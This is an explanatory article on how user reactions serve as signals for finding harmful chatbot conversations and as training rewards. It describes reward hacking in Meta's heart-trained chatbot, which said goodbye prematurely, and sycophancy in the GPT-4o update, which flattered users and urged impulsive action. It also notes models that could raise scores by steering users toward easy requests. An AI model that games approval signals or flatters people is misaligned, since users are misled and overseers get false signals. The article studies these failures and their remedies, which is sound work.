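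The same signal is right much more often where problems are common. If it worked equally well for moderate or severe potential of any kind, about 34 percent of its flags would be correct in conversations about health, where the rate of such potential is 5 percent, and 47 percent in conversations about relationships, where the rate is 8 percent. An operator could therefore limit the search to these topics, although many of the cases found would be less serious.

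Requiring two signals would also reduce false alarms. If a second signal had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, a conversation that triggered both would be harmful about 7 percent of the time. But requiring both would catch only a quarter of the harmful conversations. In practice, the second signal might add little information, because complaints, rephrasing and thumbs-down ratings all tend to depend on the same user noticing the same problem.

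If only 0.75 percent of the conversations a signal flags are harmful, a single flag doesn't justify warning a user or retraining a model. The signal is still useful for choosing which conversations to review. On average, a reviewer will find seven or eight harmful conversations in 1,000 flagged ones, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 chosen at random.

A thumbs-down might not help reviewers find harmful conversations. Suppose users give one to 15 percent of the harmful conversations they rate and 20 percent of the others. Reviewers who read only the conversations with a thumbs-down would then find harm less often than if they chose at random. Reading only those with a thumbs-up would barely help, raising the share that are harmful from 0.076 to 0.081 percent.

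The hypothetical signal can also help compare two versions of a chatbot. If the new version doubled the rate of harm, the share of conversations that triggered the signal would rise only from 5.03 to 5.07 percent. A slight change in false alarms, perhaps because the new version writes longer answers, could easily hide that rise. Reviewing the flagged conversations is more reliable than comparing these shares. Reviewers would need to read about 3,100 flagged conversations from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling in harm, compared with about 31,000 random conversations from each.

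This comparison is fair only if the signal catches the same share of harmful conversations in both versions. If the new version is more persuasive, its users may object less often. Suppose the number of harmful conversations doubles but the share that triggers the signal falls from half to a quarter. Reviewers would then find as many harmful conversations as before and conclude that nothing had changed.

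## Training assistants on user reactions: Meta and GPT-4o

Training a chatbot to get a particular reaction from users is especially likely to change what that reaction shows about an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan give the example of a system that controls some of the cars on a road. Its designers want shorter commutes and might reward it for higher speeds, because commutes tend to be shorter at higher speeds when people drive normally. But the system could raise highway speeds by holding cars back on the entrance ramps, which would make many commutes longer.

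Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a reward tracks the real goal under existing behavior, but a system trained to maximize that reward does worse on the real goal than before.

### How training changes a signal

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a trait more common. In the idealized training they analyze, the probability of each response changes like this:

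new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. A trait spreads if the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for responses that have it than for responses that don't. Because of the exponential, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones.

Suppose half of a chatbot's responses to some question are honest and half are flattering. Honest responses always get a reward of 1. One in ten flattering responses is especially charming and gets 5, while the rest get 0. Honest responses therefore get a higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5. With weak training (β = 0.1), the share of flattering responses falls slightly, from 50 to 49 percent. With strong training (β = 1), it rises to 85 percent, so a company that checked only a lightly trained version would miss the problem.

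Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the highest-scoring of several responses. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's responses are farewells, which always score highest, and the company picks the best of four. It will pick a farewell 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent of the time. If it trains the chatbot to imitate the chosen responses and then picks the best of four again, it will pick a farewell 81 percent of the time. In the original data, the farewells may have gone mostly to satisfied users who were about to leave. Now most users get one, so a farewell is no longer evidence of satisfaction.

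### Meta's love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, to get "love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a message. Users give a heart to about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, and this link was somewhat stronger than for thumbs-up. However, return visits are themselves an ambiguous sign of success.

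The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict whether a message would get one. They then applied it to ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen when it tested that version on users. The correlation is strong, but nobody had trained those ten versions to get hearts, so it could not show what would happen once somebody did.

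The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data hardly helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward.

The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on the love reward. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts per version.

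| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Change in love reactions from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. At the rates in the table, about 20,800 more of those messages would contain the word "bye", or 74 for every additional heart. The smaller increase is less certain than it looks, because its 95 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent and the calculation treats every message as independent, even though some came from the same person.

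### Why the chatbot said "bye"

Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. This is an example of confounding, because getting what they came for may lead to both the farewell and the heart. The correlation is harmless if the reward model is only used to predict hearts, but a chatbot trained on those predictions can say goodbye to people who are not finished.

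When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and it did so again after each further message. Both trained versions also ended their responses with about half as many questions, such as how else they could help. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat itself. But the moderate version's rate of "bye" had nearly tripled, so the problem seems to have been a matter of degree.

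The other visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The study did not separate the effects of the tone and the farewells, so we can't tell how many of the extra hearts the farewells produced.

Han and colleagues suggest making helpfulness a condition instead of one item in a sum. This invented example uses their weights and simplifies their training, which applied each reward to its own set of prompts:

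| Reply | Helpfulness | Love | Total, love weight 0.1 | Total, love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user needs | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Says goodbye | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

With the higher weight, the farewell wins even though it is less helpful. If replies needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.7, the farewell would lose at any weight. It could still win when the user was leaving, because it would then score well for helpfulness.

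The researchers did not test this remedy. It would probably work well for premature farewells, which a helpfulness model can easily detect. It would help less with errors that the helpfulness model also misses. For example, an answer about ibuprofen that left out the kidney warning might pass the threshold and then be preferred for its warm tone.

Another common remedy is to penalize the model for departing from its original behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a penalty can guarantee an improvement in the real goal if it is of the right kind and strong enough. Meta's training already included a penalty of the usual kind, but "bye" still spread.

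### A later failure at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of another Meta model, which plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and was developed to increase engagement. For the twelfth version, a reward model rated the new responses higher than the old ones 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testers. When Meta tried this version on users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent.

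In the twelfth character model, the reward model's scores no longer predicted users' behavior. A live test can detect this because it measures that behavior. The problem with hearts was different. The heart-trained versions did get more hearts, so the reward model had predicted users' reactions correctly, but hearts were no longer a reliable sign of helpfulness. A live test can't detect that unless it also measures something other than users' behavior.

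Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning. They also concluded that models of user reactions are unsuitable as direct rewards, for two reasons. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common. They also rarely give one to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so training on thumbs-up favors long answers over questions. For the ibuprofen user, a question about her kidneys might have been the safest first reply.

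Meta still uses predicted reactions to help rank candidate responses for training data. This applies the same pressure more weakly, since choosing the best of several responses also makes whatever trait scores well more common.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

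The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As in the farewell example, adding a reward can change which response scores highest even if the old rewards stay the same. OpenAI's account does not include the reward weights or an estimate of how much of the problem came from the thumbs data alone.

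Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and most of the company's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update and later said that doing so was the wrong decision.

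By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They later reported that OpenAI had looked at more than ratings, and that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. If so,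 the return rate, which reflects more than a single response, also favored the sycophantic model.

Restoring the earlier version was only a partial remedy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from March, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic.

### Would a correction have caught either problem?

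The main bias in Meta's hearts was their timing. Researchers could treat the end of a conversation like a position in search results and give less weight to hearts that arrive there. If users gave hearts to 0.3 percent of closing messages and 0.1 percent of others, a heart on a closing message would count a third as much as one on any other message. This would remove some of the reward for saying goodbye. But a farewell can end a conversation, whereas a search result doesn't determine its own position, so correcting for the ending could hide part of the farewell's effect.

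Meta could learn more from an experiment that randomly adds a farewell to some replies and leaves otherwise identical ones alone. If both kinds got the same number of hearts, the farewell did not cause them. If the farewell increased the number of hearts, Meta would still have to determine whether it helped anyone.

GPT-4o users apparently approved of flattery when they received it. Random assignment had already dealt with confounding, and the response's position on the screen was unrelated to the problem. Correcting for users who gave no rating would have better estimated how many people liked the update. But if those silent users liked it too, the corrected estimate would also have supported releasing it.

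People caught both problems by looking at what the models wrote. At Meta, researchers read responses and counted the farewells, and the falling helpfulness score was a further warning. At OpenAI, testers sensed a problem before the release, and users complained publicly after it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

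Users may have complained about a model that had done well with users partly because flattery is easier to recognize when someone else receives it. A person who hears that their own business idea is promising may be pleased, while thousands of people who see the same praise for soggy cereal will find it absurd. An A/B test records each person's reaction to their own conversation. Even a small minority of critics would also be a lot of people, since OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

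### A/B tests as a release criterion

A company that releases whichever version does best in an A/B test is also choosing the best of several candidates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to a handful before testing them on users. If more flattering candidates tend to win such tests, repeated releases will make the chatbot more flattering, even without training on the ratings.

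A/B tests can also mislead when neither model flatters its users. In *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), Li gives an example in which two models get 100 users each, who all start by asking for a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90 percent of the time, but the newer one's drafts are usually excellent, which encourages users to try something harder next. On difficult emails, the newer model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the older one 30 percent.

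| Second request | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine emails | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult emails | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts | 83% | 72% |

Across both requests, the older model succeeds about 87 percent of the time and the newer one about 81 percent, although the newer one is at least as good at every task. A company that chose between them by counting copied drafts would keep the worse model. A model could also raise its score by steering people toward easy requests.

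Li proves that an A/B test and a test on the older model's requests will favor the same model if its lead on those requests meets a threshold. The threshold is the share of requests that shift between types, multiplied by the gap between the newer model's best and worst success rates. For the second request, the threshold is 0.78 × 20, or about 16 percentage points, and the newer model leads by only 4, so the two tests can disagree. Reporting success separately for routine and difficult requests would show the company which model was better.

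### The case for keeping the signals

Both companies kept using feedback. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use helps it find subtle problems its own tests miss. The GPT-4o update supports this, since public complaints exposed a failure that the automatic tests had missed. Meta also found from records of real conversations that its character model often answered Hindi speakers in English. After Meta retrained the model on such cases, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75 to 1.5 percent.

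These uses are safer than rewarding approval because someone examines the failure before deciding what to change. A reviewer who checks a conversation after a thumbs-down can dismiss the rating if the user was only annoyed by a correct answer, whereas a training algorithm that uses the rating as a reward signal will make that answer less likely. Han and colleagues likewise recommend using predicted hearts to screen new versions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

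After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy in GPT-4o's successor. For an October 2025 update, described in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI reports 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards for users in distress.

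With GPT-5.1, OpenAI also reported early measurements of mental health risks, emotional reliance and self-harm in live use. These supplement its prepared tests, which use long, difficult conversations that are closer to a worst case. Unlike ratings or return visits, the live measurements track harm directly, so they can show more harm even while users' approval rises.

Companies still have commercial reasons to pursue users' approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.
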